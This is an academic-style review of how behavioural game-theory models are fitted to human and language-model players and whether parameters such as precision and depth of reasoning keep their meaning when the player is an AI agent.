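A good fit is weak support for a parameter's meaning if the model would have fitted any behaviour. Quantal response equilibrium has this problem in its general form, where a player adds a random error to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one distribution of errors, but the definition allows others. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that researchers who may choose the distribution freely can reproduce any behaviour in any normal-form game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

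Suppose that 90 per cent of street vendors go to the square. The square is then worth 13 cents on average and the side street 20, so most vendors are choosing the worse place. A quantal response equilibrium can explain this if vendors value the side street correctly but misjudge the square, overrating it by 10 cents nine times in ten and underrating it by 90 cents the rest of the time. These errors average zero. When vendors overrate the square, they think it is worth 23 cents and go there, which happens 90 per cent of the time. The model therefore fits perfectly, with all vendors holding correct beliefs about the others.

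The logit version could not do this. In this game its symmetric equilibrium puts between 50 and 67 per cent of vendors in the square, whatever the precision, so an observed share of 90 per cent would count against it. But for any share between those limits, some value of λ fits exactly, so a perfect fit in this one game would be weak evidence for the model. Haile and colleagues note that the logit form can be much more restrictive when players have three or more actions, and they recommend simulating the range of behaviour that a model allows in the games at hand. They do not regard their theorem as an argument against quantal response equilibrium itself, because it shows only that the added assumptions about errors are what make the model testable.

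Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in the 2026 journal version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, turn this advice into a number. They generate artificial behaviour at random, subject to a few weak conditions, and fit the model to each artificial dataset. The model's restrictiveness is

$$r = \frac{\text{average error of the model at its best-fitting values}}{\text{average error of a simple baseline}}.$$

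A value of 0 means that the model can fit anything, and a value of 1 means that it fits random behaviour no better than the baseline does.

They illustrate the measure with datasets of two numbers between 0 and 1. One model allows only datasets in which the second number is larger. Another divides the possible datasets into a fine grid and allows every other cell. Each model matches half of all datasets exactly, but every dataset is close to one that the grid model allows, so its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

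Counting parameters does not reveal such differences. The version of cumulative prospect theory tested, a leading account of how people value gambles, has three parameters. It achieves 95 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline on real data, but its restrictiveness is only 0.28, so it would also have fitted most other sensible patterns. The models of play in games are far more restrictive. The table gives their scores on 466 three-action games and the fitted values from an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020). Completeness here is the share of the possible improvement over uniform random play that a model achieves.

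| Model | Restrictiveness | Completeness | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 0.992 | 43.6% | τ = 0.5 |
| Logit level-1 | 0.970 | 72.7% | λ = 0.02 |
| Poisson-QCH | 0.971 | 72.9% | τ = 1.4, λ = 0.11 |

In the logit level-1 model, every player makes a quantal response as if the opponent chose at random. All three models fit real behaviour far better than artificial behaviour, so flexibility cannot explain their success.

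But a model's restrictiveness does not establish what its parameters mean. Logit level-1 and Poisson-QCH are equally restrictive and predict almost equally well, yet they describe players differently. In Poisson-QCH, a quarter of players choose at random, while the others think one or more steps ahead and are fairly sensitive to payoffs. In logit level-1, everyone thinks exactly one step ahead and is less than a fifth as sensitive to payoffs. Someone who fitted only Poisson-QCH might report an average of 1.4 thinking steps as a finding, although a model that fixes the number at one for everyone predicts about equally well.

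In the 2020 version, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted Poisson-QCH to 100 sets of artificial behaviour produced by a random-number generator. The estimates of τ averaged 1.05, which is close to the 1.12 that Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated for people and within the range that Camerer and colleagues consider plausible. This probably happened because the precision was very low, averaging 0.02. When all levels choose almost at random, the number of levels hardly affects the predictions, so the fitting procedure can return almost any value of τ. A plausible τ is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless the precision is high enough for the levels to behave differently.

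Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that held-out scoring cannot distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because the researcher still picks the parameter values that fit the training data. Einsiedler proposes treating the plausible range of each parameter as part of the theory. The researcher then draws parameter values from the range that earlier research supports, instead of fitting them, and scores the resulting predictions. For a cognitive hierarchy, this could mean drawing a value of τ between one and two before looking at any choices.

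Einsiedler applied the method to three theories about gambles. The theories' formulas alone ruled out little behaviour, but limiting the parameters to values that the literature considers plausible ruled out most of the rest. With values from the literature, expected utility theory kept 85 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, cumulative prospect theory kept 66 per cent, and disappointment aversion, a theory in which people especially dislike outcomes worse than they expected, kept only 3 per cent. Almost all of disappointment aversion's predictive success therefore depended on fitting its parameters to the data. Part of any loss comes from averaging over a range of values instead of using a single good one.

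## Do models built for people predict the unseen choices of AI agents?

Only a few studies have fitted behavioural models to language models and scored them on held-out play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four language models at repeated rock-paper-scissors. A behavioural model made for people predicted the language models' play much better than chance, but programs that a computer search had tailored to each agent did better still. Wang and colleagues also read those programs as accounts of how each agent plays, which is harder to justify than using them for prediction.

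### Five kinds of player, fifteen opponents

Each game lasts 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The opponent is one of fifteen scripted bots. Seven follow a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. The other eight track patterns in the player's moves and counter the predicted next move. A player who works out a bot's pattern can beat it.

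The human data come from an earlier study by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games against every bot. Each move was a fresh query that contained the whole history of the game. The prompt they print gives the winner of each past round but no points, so the language models may never have received the reward values used in the behavioural models.

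The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. GPT OSS 120B played worse as the game went on.

Wang and colleagues used the odd-numbered games to search for models and the even-numbered games to test them. They refitted each model's parameters on half of the even-numbered games, scored the model on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The score is a normalised likelihood, roughly the typical probability that a model gives to the move made, so a model of random play scores one third. The same fifteen bots appear in both sets of games, so the test shows how well a model predicts new games against familiar opponents, but not how well it predicts play against new opponents or in other games.

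### A model made for people, and a search for better ones

Nash equilibrium, which here means choosing each move a third of the time, served as the baseline. The model made for people was a version of experience-weighted attraction, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999 to describe how people learn over repeated play. Each action $j$ has an attraction $A_j$, and every round changes it as follows:

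$$A_j \leftarrow \frac{\phi N A_j + [\delta + (1-\delta)\,I_j]\,u_j}{\rho N + 1}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the payoff that action $j$ earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's move. $I_j$ is 1 for the action played and 0 for the others, $N$ measures past experience, and $\phi$ and $\rho$ set how quickly that experience fades. The parameter $\delta$ is the weight on missed payoffs, ranging from 0, where the player learns only from the payoffs it received, to 1, where it learns equally from those it missed. A logit rule then turns attractions into choice probabilities.

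Wang and colleagues adapted the model to a fixed opponent by keeping separate attractions for each of the 81 combinations of both players' last two moves. They added a second set of attractions to forecast the opponent's moves. They also trained a recurrent neural network, which can pick up sequential patterns without any theory of the player.

The tailored programs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs to improve their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the edits, starting from a program equivalent to random play. Each program takes the last round's moves and reward, updates a memory, and returns a probability for each next move. It has at most ten fitted parameters. The search favoured programs with a high cross-validated likelihood and a low "Halstead effort", which estimates how hard code is to understand from the number and variety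 of its symbols.

### How well they predicted

The table compares the best-predicting program for each player with the neural network, then describes the simpler program that Wang and colleagues chose to interpret.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program against the network | About equal | Better | Better | Better | About equal |
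| Size of the opponent model | 3 | 3×3 | 3×3 | 3×3×3 | 3 |
| Size of the table of action values | 3×3×3 | 3×3×3 | 3×3×3 | 3×3×3 | 3 |
| Updates values of moves not played | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The searched programs beat experience-weighted attraction on all five datasets (p < 0.001 for each). Wang and colleagues attribute the network's losses to overfitting, but the largest layers they tried had only 16 units, so the network may also have been too small. Matching the network therefore doesn't show that a program has captured everything predictable about a player.

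Experience-weighted attraction was outperformed on the human data too, so its poorer predictions of the language models are weak evidence that AI agents need different models from people. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by taking the program found for one player, refitting its parameters to another player's choices, and scoring its predictions. The program for people predicted every language model worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did (p < 0.001 throughout). Since the parameters were refitted, the differences must come from the programs' structure.

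Each program was bound to have some advantage on its own player's data, because the search had tuned it to that player. That advantage can be small, though. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 were almost interchangeable, with gaps of 0, 0.005 and 0.017 on those models' data, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also scored Gemini 2.5 Flash's program on games with all payoffs multiplied by ten. Its likelihood fell from 0.491 to 0.462, a drop they call relatively minor. The program lost about 18 per cent of its advantage over random play.

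### From program to mechanism

According to Wang and colleagues, the programs differ mainly in the size of the opponent model. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B record how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs record which move tends to follow each of the opponent's moves, and the GPT 5.1 program uses the opponent's last two moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents. They also say that the programs are hypotheses and not ground truth, and several details of the study support that caution.

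For every player, many programs predicted almost equally well. Wang and colleagues interpreted the simplest program on the frontier of fit and simplicity that scored within 0.005 of the best. That margin hardly changes any single prediction, but for a program scoring about 0.49, losing 0.005 makes a 300-round game about 20 times less probable. A more complex program may therefore have captured something real that the chosen one leaves out. The researchers also used scores from the test games both to choose the program and to evaluate it.

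To check that the chosen programs were typical, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the ideas in each program on the frontier for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the programs that fitted well included some opponent modelling, and nearly all learned the values of actions. But this check records only whether a program has an opponent model, and the conclusion about winning depends on how large that model is.

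A model's size is also hard to judge from its code, because a table of action values can implicitly model the opponent. Suppose that after a certain pair of moves, a bot plays rock 90 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 5 per cent each. A player who updates the value of every move, including those not played, will learn that rock is worth 0.10 points on average, paper 2.65 and scissors −0.75. Only one mix of bot moves produces those three values, so the table implicitly contains a forecast of the bot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's program has such a table, with separate values for each of the nine pairs of last moves, while its labelled opponent model distinguishes only the bot's three possible last moves. The table may therefore hold more information about the opponent than the opponent model does. Removing each part separately and rescoring the program would help to show which one matters, but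 Wang and colleagues report no such test.

In the program for people, what the opponent model represents depends on a fitted parameter. The program keeps a running record of the opponent's moves and updates it at a rate between 0 and 1. If the rate is near 0, the record holds long-run frequencies, as Wang and colleagues describe, but if it is near 1, the record holds little more than the opponent's last move, and the program responds to the latest pair of moves. Wang and colleagues print the code for all five programs but not the fitted values, so readers cannot tell which description applies.

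The missing values also matter for GPT OSS 120B. Its program has a parameter called "switch bonus", and Wang and colleagues list the program as having a bias towards changing moves. When the last two moves differ, the code adds the bonus to both of them. After rock and then paper, for example, rock and paper each get the bonus and scissors does not. If nothing else distinguished the three moves, a bonus of 1 on the logit scale would raise the chance of repeating paper from 33 to 42 per cent. A positive bonus therefore encourages the agent to repeat its last move, and only a negative one encourages it to switch.

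Changes in some parameters can also offset changes in others. In the program for people, doubling the fitted values of a win, a loss and a tie, doubling the bias towards repeating a move, and halving the precision would change the predictions only through two terms that depend on the size of the outcome. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, argue that searches of this kind often favour prediction over identifiable parameters. Their system, which they tested on human data, looks for parameters that are strongly correlated or barely vary between people, and has a language model simplify the program. A language model treated as one player has only one set of fitted values, so it has no direct counterpart to variation between people.

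Wang and colleagues do not report a parameter recovery test or a test of whether AlphaEvolve can find a known program from the choices that program generates. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), which describes another automated search for theories of human choice, began by testing whether the search could identify simulated players' known strategies from their choices.

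The search may also have favoured human-like explanations. In the printed prompt, the researchers ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for "candidate models of human behavior", and it presumably learned about such models from the research literature. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, warn that searches guided by language models inherit biases from their training data, and that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. All five programs combine value learning with opponent modelling, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that people and language models share those mechanisms.

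Pooling the data may also explain why the opponent model for people is smaller. Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone because most people had played only one game. If some people follow the opponent's sequences closely and others ignore them, the pattern will be weaker in the pooled choices than in the attentive players' choices, and the search may produce a simpler program. The data for each language model come from one agent, so they do not have this problem.

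### Other tests on held-out play

A model of an AI agent should at least predict better than the agent's own average behaviour. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* makes this comparison for a bluffing game. Players receive a private number from 1 to 6, claim that number or a higher one, and may challenge each other's claims. For players with low numbers, a single fitted bluff rate predicted held-out choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model tested. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 11 per cent of these cases. Its bluff rate gave held-out choices a typical probability of 70 per cent, while quantal response equilibrium gave them 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss, because its fitted precision was about zero.

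This is weaker evidence against quantal response than it seems, because the fitted model was based on an earlier description of the game, whose payoffs did not match the rules the language models played under. A player who responded sensibly to the real payoffs could look indifferent to the ones in the fitted model. Comparison with a base rate is still a useful standard. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) makes this comparison for each held-out game by subtracting the log probability under the agent's own frequencies from the log probability under the fitted model.

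Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, went further by predicting play in one kind of game from play in another. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas that involved paying into a public good, preventing a shared loss and harvesting a common resource. Each language model played against a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. Their behavioural model values an outcome as

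$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E\right\},$$

where $X$ is the agent's money, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ the benefit to the environment. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ stand for concern about money, inequality and the environment, while $\theta_a$ is the share of the concern about money that goes to the partner. Five more parameters describe how the agent turns these values into choices: precision, discounting of the future, the chance of planning only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat moves, and a rate of random lapses.

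Abels and colleagues gave the language models 24 personas with different priorities. They held out whole scenarios, so no scenario appeared in both the fitting and test data. The full behavioural model predicted better on all six measures and in every game than versions with preference weights fixed to match the persona.

Abels and colleagues then applied the fitted parameters to a different game without refitting them. In most cases, the transferred model predicted the agent's actual choice at least as often as a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences did. It also always gave the agent's choices a higher probability than the planner did, but they acknowledge that the planner is easy to beat on this measure because it gave almost no probability to any action except the one it ranked highest.

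The fitted weights can be compared with the persona instructions. When the persona cared only about the environment, the intended $\theta_{env}$ was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 in the public-good game, 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.42 in the common-resource game. The language models may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-resource game. But restraint in that game can both protect the resource and raise the agent's own earnings, so it may have been hard to tell concern for the environment from concern for money. Abels and colleagues caution that fitting preferences and decision-making together does not separate them uniquely.

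## Do the parameters keep their meaning when the player is an AI agent?

Researchers named these parameters with human players in mind, and AI agents differ from people in ways that matter for what each parameter means. A developer can change how random an agent's choices are, which affects precision. A researcher can ask an agent the same question a thousand times without the agent remembering its earlier answers, which affects level shares. The agent's training data may also have included material about the game, which would affect depth of reasoning.

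### Precision and sampling temperature

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, $z$, and then draws a token at random. If the model answers immediately with the name of an action, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}},$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. This has the same form as quantal best response. If the scores were proportional to expected payoffs, so that $z_a = c\,u_a$, the two formulas would match exactly, with

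$$\lambda = \frac{c}{T}.$$

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) points out that halving the temperature would then double the precision. If λ is 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the street vendor who expects a five-cent advantage in the square goes there 73 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, λ is 0.4 and the vendor goes there 88 per cent of the time, although the model's scores have not changed.

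A fitted λ therefore describes the agent together with its temperature setting. Abels and colleagues ran their language models at a temperature of 0.6. In each game, they collected ten replies to each of 100 scenarios, to help show how variable an agent's choices are, and one reply to each of 400 others. Their precision estimates still include whatever randomness that temperature adds. If the link above held, a researcher could remove the effect by reporting λ multiplied by $T$.

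The link between λ and temperature depends on scores being proportional to payoffs, with constant $c$. Checking that λ doubles when the temperature is halved does not test this. Suppose the score of whichever action the prompt lists first is also raised by $b$. The log odds of choosing that action are then $(c\,\Delta u + b)/T$, where $\Delta u$ is its payoff advantage. Halving the temperature doubles these log odds even if $c$ is zero and payoffs have no influence. A better test is to change the payoffs at a fixed temperature.

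Foster's matching-pennies data allow such a test. In one version of the game, Gemma 4, answering without reasoning, chose "Left" in 20.8 per cent of replies when the base prize was $10, 39.8 per cent when it was $100 and 24.8 per cent when it was $1,000. If its scores were proportional to payoffs and its beliefs about the opponent had not changed, it would almost never have chosen "Left" at $100.

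Written reasoning breaks the link in another way. If $r$ is the text that an agent writes before answering, then

$$\Pr(a) = \sum_r \Pr(r)\,\Pr(a \mid r).$$

Once the agent has written that the square is worth more, it will almost certainly answer "square" at any ordinary sampling temperature. Most of the randomness is in the reasoning it writes before answering, and errors in that reasoning need not become rarer when they would lose more money. An agent that calculates two expected payoffs correctly will pick the larger one as reliably when they differ by one cent as when they differ by fifty.

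Halving the temperature also need not double λ. Suppose an agent finds the better place only if it gets two steps of arithmetic right, and each step is a choice between two digits that it gets right 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. It then picks the better place 81 per cent of the time. At half the temperature, it gets each step right 98.8 per cent of the time and picks the better place 97.6 per cent of the time. With a gap of five cents, the fitted λ rises from 0.29 to 0.74, a factor of about two and a half. Another agent might start by choosing one of three equally likely methods, two of which lead to the better place. It would pick that place 67 per cent of the time at any temperature, and λ would stay at 0.14.

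Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini a ball drawn from one of two boxes and asked it to give calculations and then say which box the ball came from. They ran 400 scenarios 20 times each at every temperature. The fitted λ fell from 13.25 at a temperature of 0.5 to 8.93 at 1, a ratio of 1.48 instead of 2. They take this fall as confirmation that language models respond quantally. But the standard errors in their appendix are so large that the results are compatible both with λ halving and with no change.

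λ can also mislead when the agent is not pursuing the payoffs used in the fit. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted λ to the full range of claims in their bluffing game, not just to the decision whether to bluff. The values for five language models ran from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all five had a λ of zero, which is supposed to mean random play. Yet cooperation in that game stayed between 89 and 95 per cent. The payoff formula used in the fit mostly favoured defection against a cooperative partner. Because λ cannot be negative, a player who consistently takes the action that the formula ranks lower gets the same value as one who tosses a coin.

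### Many people or many samples

In an experiment on people, a level-0 share of 30 per cent means that three players in ten do not reason about others. When all the choices come from one AI agent, it means only that three replies in ten look like level-0 play. Both readings predict the same choices within any single game, but they differ across games. If each person has a fixed level, the probability that one person makes choices $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in $n$ games is

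$$\sum_k \alpha_k \prod_g \pi_k(a_g).$$

If an agent answers each game in a fresh conversation, nothing carries over from one reply to the next, and the probability is

$$\prod_g \sum_k \alpha_k\, \pi_k(a_g).$$

Suppose level-1 players choose left and level-2 players choose right in each of two games, and the levels are equally common. Half of the people then choose left twice and half choose right twice. The agent's pairs of replies are split evenly among all four combinations. Fitting a model to pooled choices cannot reveal this difference, so a good fit does not show that the agent has a stable level.

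Cognitive hierarchy models have a further problem because τ sets both how often the player reasons to each depth and what the player believes about how deeply others reason. Using one parameter for both makes sense when all the players come from one population and know its make-up. But an agent playing against a person or a different language model has no reason to expect its opponent's reasoning levels to follow the distribution of levels in its own replies.

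Sampling one agent repeatedly may also fail to reproduce the spread of human choices. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Po Han Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models on a beauty contest and a public goods game. In the beauty contest, each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, while human guesses spread across several. In the public goods game, a higher temperature widened the spread of opening contributions, but no combination of settings reproduced the human distribution. Pooling agents with different settings raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar contrast in repeated rock-paper-scissors. People followed various rules after winning or losing, whereas after more than 70 per cent of their losses, GPT-4o and o1 switched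 to the move that their previous move would have beaten.

An agent's τ and a human τ can therefore be different quantities. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 models "outperform humans" in one game because their τ is higher. The human τ averages over different people, while each model's τ averages over repeated runs of one system.

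### Depth of reasoning

The table lists the main studies that fit levels or precision to language models, or use those ideas to interpret their play. All the systems these studies tested now have stronger successors.

| Study | Systems | Games | Model fitted and values found | Held-out scoring or recovery check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 22, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 13 one-shot games, 30 runs each | Truncated quantal response equilibrium; τ from 0.00 to 4.74 | Neither in the main text |
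| *CHBench* | Six, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | 15 matrix games, 30 rounds each | Level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy; mean level from 0.44 to 1.25 | Neither in the main text |
| Zheng and colleagues | Six, including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 | Rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma | None; compares choice frequencies with human data | Neither |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Beauty contest and public goods game | None; compares play with level-k predictions and human data | Neither |
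| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Seven, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bluffing and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, among others | Quantal response equilibrium; λ from 0.53 to 1.11 in the first and zero in the second | Both |

Jia and colleagues use a cognitive hierarchy in which a player's precision is its level multiplied by a scaling factor, γ. They fit τ and γ separately to each game. The scaling factor is meant to absorb the effects of context so that τ measures reasoning, but o1's τ was 4.74 in one competitive game and 0.07 in a game that mixed cooperation with competition. These values imply that about 1 per cent of its play was at level 0 in the first game and 93 per cent in the second.

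Fitting one game at a time probably explains some of this instability. In a symmetric game with two actions, 30 replies give a single proportion, from which the procedure has to estimate both τ and γ. Suppose one action always pays a point more than the other and the agent takes it 75 per cent of the time. The model fits equally well with a τ of 0.69 and a very large γ, or with a τ of 3 and a γ of 0.4. When an agent always picks the best action, the data may set no upper limit on τ. That is probably why six of the 22 models have a τ of exactly 4.225 in each of two coordination games, a value more likely to reflect where the search stopped than how deeply those models reason.

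*CHBench* fits each system's choices with two hierarchy models, level-k and Poisson, which rank the systems' depth of reasoning differently. Llama 3.1 had the highest mean level of the six systems under the level-k model, at 1.13, but scored 0.75 under the Poisson model, well behind GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *CHBench* reports that levels hardly varied across opponents and takes this as evidence that its measure is robust. But the baseline prompt calls the other player only "your opponent" and gives no history of earlier rounds. Because the agent couldn't tell opponents apart, the result cannot show whether its level reflects its capacity or its beliefs about the opponent. When the prompt did include past rounds, DeepSeek-V3's variance across opponents rose ninefold under the level-k model but fell by more than half under the Poisson model.

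Even a stable level measures steps of reasoning only if the agent works out its answer. An agent could guess 33 in the beauty contest by taking two thirds of 50 or by recalling descriptions of the game.

Teo argues that Qwen 2.5 models recall a response suited to the type of game and then stick to it. The experiment tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical compression (quantisation), framing, and presence or absence of instruction tuning. In the ten-round public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at all six model sizes.

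The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when told that the game had no fixed end. But when told that it was in the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature, even though its contribution could no longer influence later play. Teo concludes that the model recognised the kind of game without working backwards from the end.

The choices alone don't establish that conclusion. All four players in a group were copies of the same agent, so contributions could also hold steady if each agent adjusted its contribution to what the others had just given. An agent might also contribute in the last round because it was trained to be cooperative. The largest model adjusted its contribution when the prompt stated what the others would give, which suggests that it used at least some details of the game. Teo notes that the description covers behaviour, not internal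 computation, and cites another benchmark in which stronger models defect in the last round.

Results from the beauty contest suggest more clearly that a level may not count steps of reasoning. The model with 32 billion parameters guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so it is two steps down from 100 but less than a third of a step down from 50, the usual starting point for level-0 play. The model with three billion parameters guessed about 0.9 under four-bit compression, which would be nearly ten steps from 50, and about 44.5 under eight-bit compression. Storing a model's weights less precisely is unlikely to make it reason ten steps ahead, and Teo treats the lower guess as an artefact.

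Zheng and colleagues found that some models' cooperation depended on how the prompt described future rounds, even when there would be none. Their prisoner's dilemma either had a fixed number of rounds or continued after each round with a stated probability. A continuation probability of zero means the game lasts one round, just like a fixed length of one, and people cooperated about equally in the two cases, at 9 and 10 per cent. The six language models cooperated 33 per cent of the time with a continuation probability of zero and 16 per cent in the fixed one-round game. Two Claude models account for nearly all of this gap. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time with a continuation probability of zero and 38 per cent of the time in the fixed one-round game.

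### What would make a value implausible?

Expectations based on people may not apply to AI agents. The view that τ should lie between one and two rests partly on the limits of human working memory. An agent that writes out its reasoning can keep intermediate results in the text, so a τ of 15.9, which looked absurd for people, might be possible for it. An infinite λ is normal for an agent that answers immediately at a temperature of zero. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared their fitted λ values with human ones in the first version of their paper, but removed the comparison from the corrected version because λ depends on the units of payoff and on temperature. They now treat λ as a summary of choices that depends on the payoffs and the language model.

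This argument, taken to its conclusion, makes the plausibility test useless. If no value of τ could be surprising, no value could be evidence against interpreting τ as depth of reasoning, and calling it that would add no information to the estimate.

But researchers can base expectations on what they know about the agent and the game. Teo makes six predictions from the agent's settings, including that larger models will reason more deeply, that temperature will widen the spread of choices around a single level, and that compression will have no systematic effect. The last two were correct on average. The prediction about size was less accurate in the beauty contest, where two of the six models did not fit the expected order. Teo reports a p-value of 0.042 for the order of the other four, which is the one-in-24 chance that four numbers fall in a given order. It means little because the two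 exceptions were left out.

Instructions also give reasons to expect particular parameter values, as with the personas that Abels and colleagues gave their agents. A similar check would work for levels of reasoning. If a prompt says that the opponent chooses by coin toss, an agent that reasons at all should respond as a level-1 player, however deeply it could reason against another opponent. A fitted level of three would then suggest that the parameter was measuring something other than depth of reasoning.

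The structure of a game gives further expectations, often that a parameter should keep the same value across versions of the game. λ should not change when every payoff rises by the same amount. τ should not change when only the stakes do, particularly in a model like Jia and colleagues', where γ is meant to absorb context. Yet Claude 3 Opus had a τ of 1.13 in the basic version of one competitive game and 0.04 in the low-stakes version.

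Researchers need to state such expectations before fitting, because afterwards they can explain almost any value. Jia and colleagues suggest that o1's high τ in competitive games reflects training for "rational, goal-oriented decision-making" and that DeepSeek-R1's strength in cooperative games comes from its reinforcement learning. Either explanation could be true. But if they had said in advance that a measure of reasoning capability should be similar across games, the same results would have been evidence against treating τ as such a measure.

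Expectations of this kind are mostly about which way a parameter should move, or when it should stay the same. They can't be used to check whether a τ of 1.1 is right for a particular agent. A failed expectation may also reveal something real about how the agent behaves. Claude 3.5 cooperated more when the prompt mentioned a continuation probability, even when that probability was zero. A model with a parameter called "weight on the future" might predict this behaviour well if the parameter had a high value, but the name would be wrong because there were no future rounds to consider.

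## How can one check that a fitted parameter measures what it is named for?

An expectation about a parameter is useful only if the parameter's value can be estimated from the data. Researchers can partly test this before an agent makes any choices by simulating choices from parameter values they pick, then checking whether fitting the model recovers those values. Later checks compare the fitted model with real choices, and the strictest ones use evidence that was not used in the fitting.

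Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, ran most of these checks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models that now have stronger successors. In one task the agents chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. In the other they chose between gambles on draws from urns, some with unclear contents. There is no other player, but the choice rule is the logit form of quantal best response:

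$$\Pr(r) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\,\eta_r)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha\,\eta_j)}, \qquad \eta_r = \sum_k \psi_{r,k}\,v_k.$$

Here $\eta_r$ is the expected utility of option $r$, $\psi_{r,k}$ is the agent's belief that the option leads to outcome $k$, and $v_k$ is the utility of that outcome, with the worst fixed at 0 and the best at 1. The parameter α, which Helzner calls sensitivity, plays the same role as λ and is unrelated to the level shares $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. To estimate beliefs, Helzner had each language model write an assessment of every claim or gamble, converted the text into 32 numbers, and fitted weights that turn those numbers into probabilities. The fitting must therefore estimate sensitivity, beliefs and utilities from the same choices, which is harder than estimating λ from a known payoff table.

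### Simulating choices from the prior

Prior predictive simulation draws parameter values from the prior and generates choices from them, which shows what kinds of agent the researcher is treating as likely. For the street vendors, a flat prior on λ from 0 to 10 for each cent puts nine tenths of its probability on vendors who take a five-cent advantage more than 99 per cent of the time, even though the prior looks neutral.

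Helzner measured the share of simulated choices that went to the option with the highest expected utility. In a small artificial task, a prior with a median α of 1 produced everything from nearly random to nearly perfect choice. In the insurance task, the same prior produced mostly random-looking agents because the options were closer in expected utility. The typical gap between the best and worst option on a menu was a little under 0.2, compared with 0.52 in the artificial task. When two options are 0.19 apart, an agent with an α of 1 picks the better one 55 per cent of the time, while an agent with an α of 20 picks it 98 per cent of the time.

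Helzner therefore moved the prior median to about 20 for insurance and 33 for the gambles, so that simulated agents would pick the best option a little over three quarters of the time. Helzner acknowledges that this target is an assumption. The exercise shows that an α of 20 has no meaning apart from the task, but it cannot show whether the real agent resembles any of the simulated ones.

### Recovering known values

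In a parameter recovery test, the researcher picks true parameter values, simulates as many choices as the real experiment will collect, fits the model, and compares the estimates with the true values. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) suggests writing a single routine that can run the experiment, simulate choices and calculate their probabilities. This prevents mismatches like the one in the bluffing game, where the fitted model and the prompt used different payoffs. But if the shared routine contains a wrong payoff, the simulated agents and the fitted model will both use it, and the recovery test will not reveal the error.

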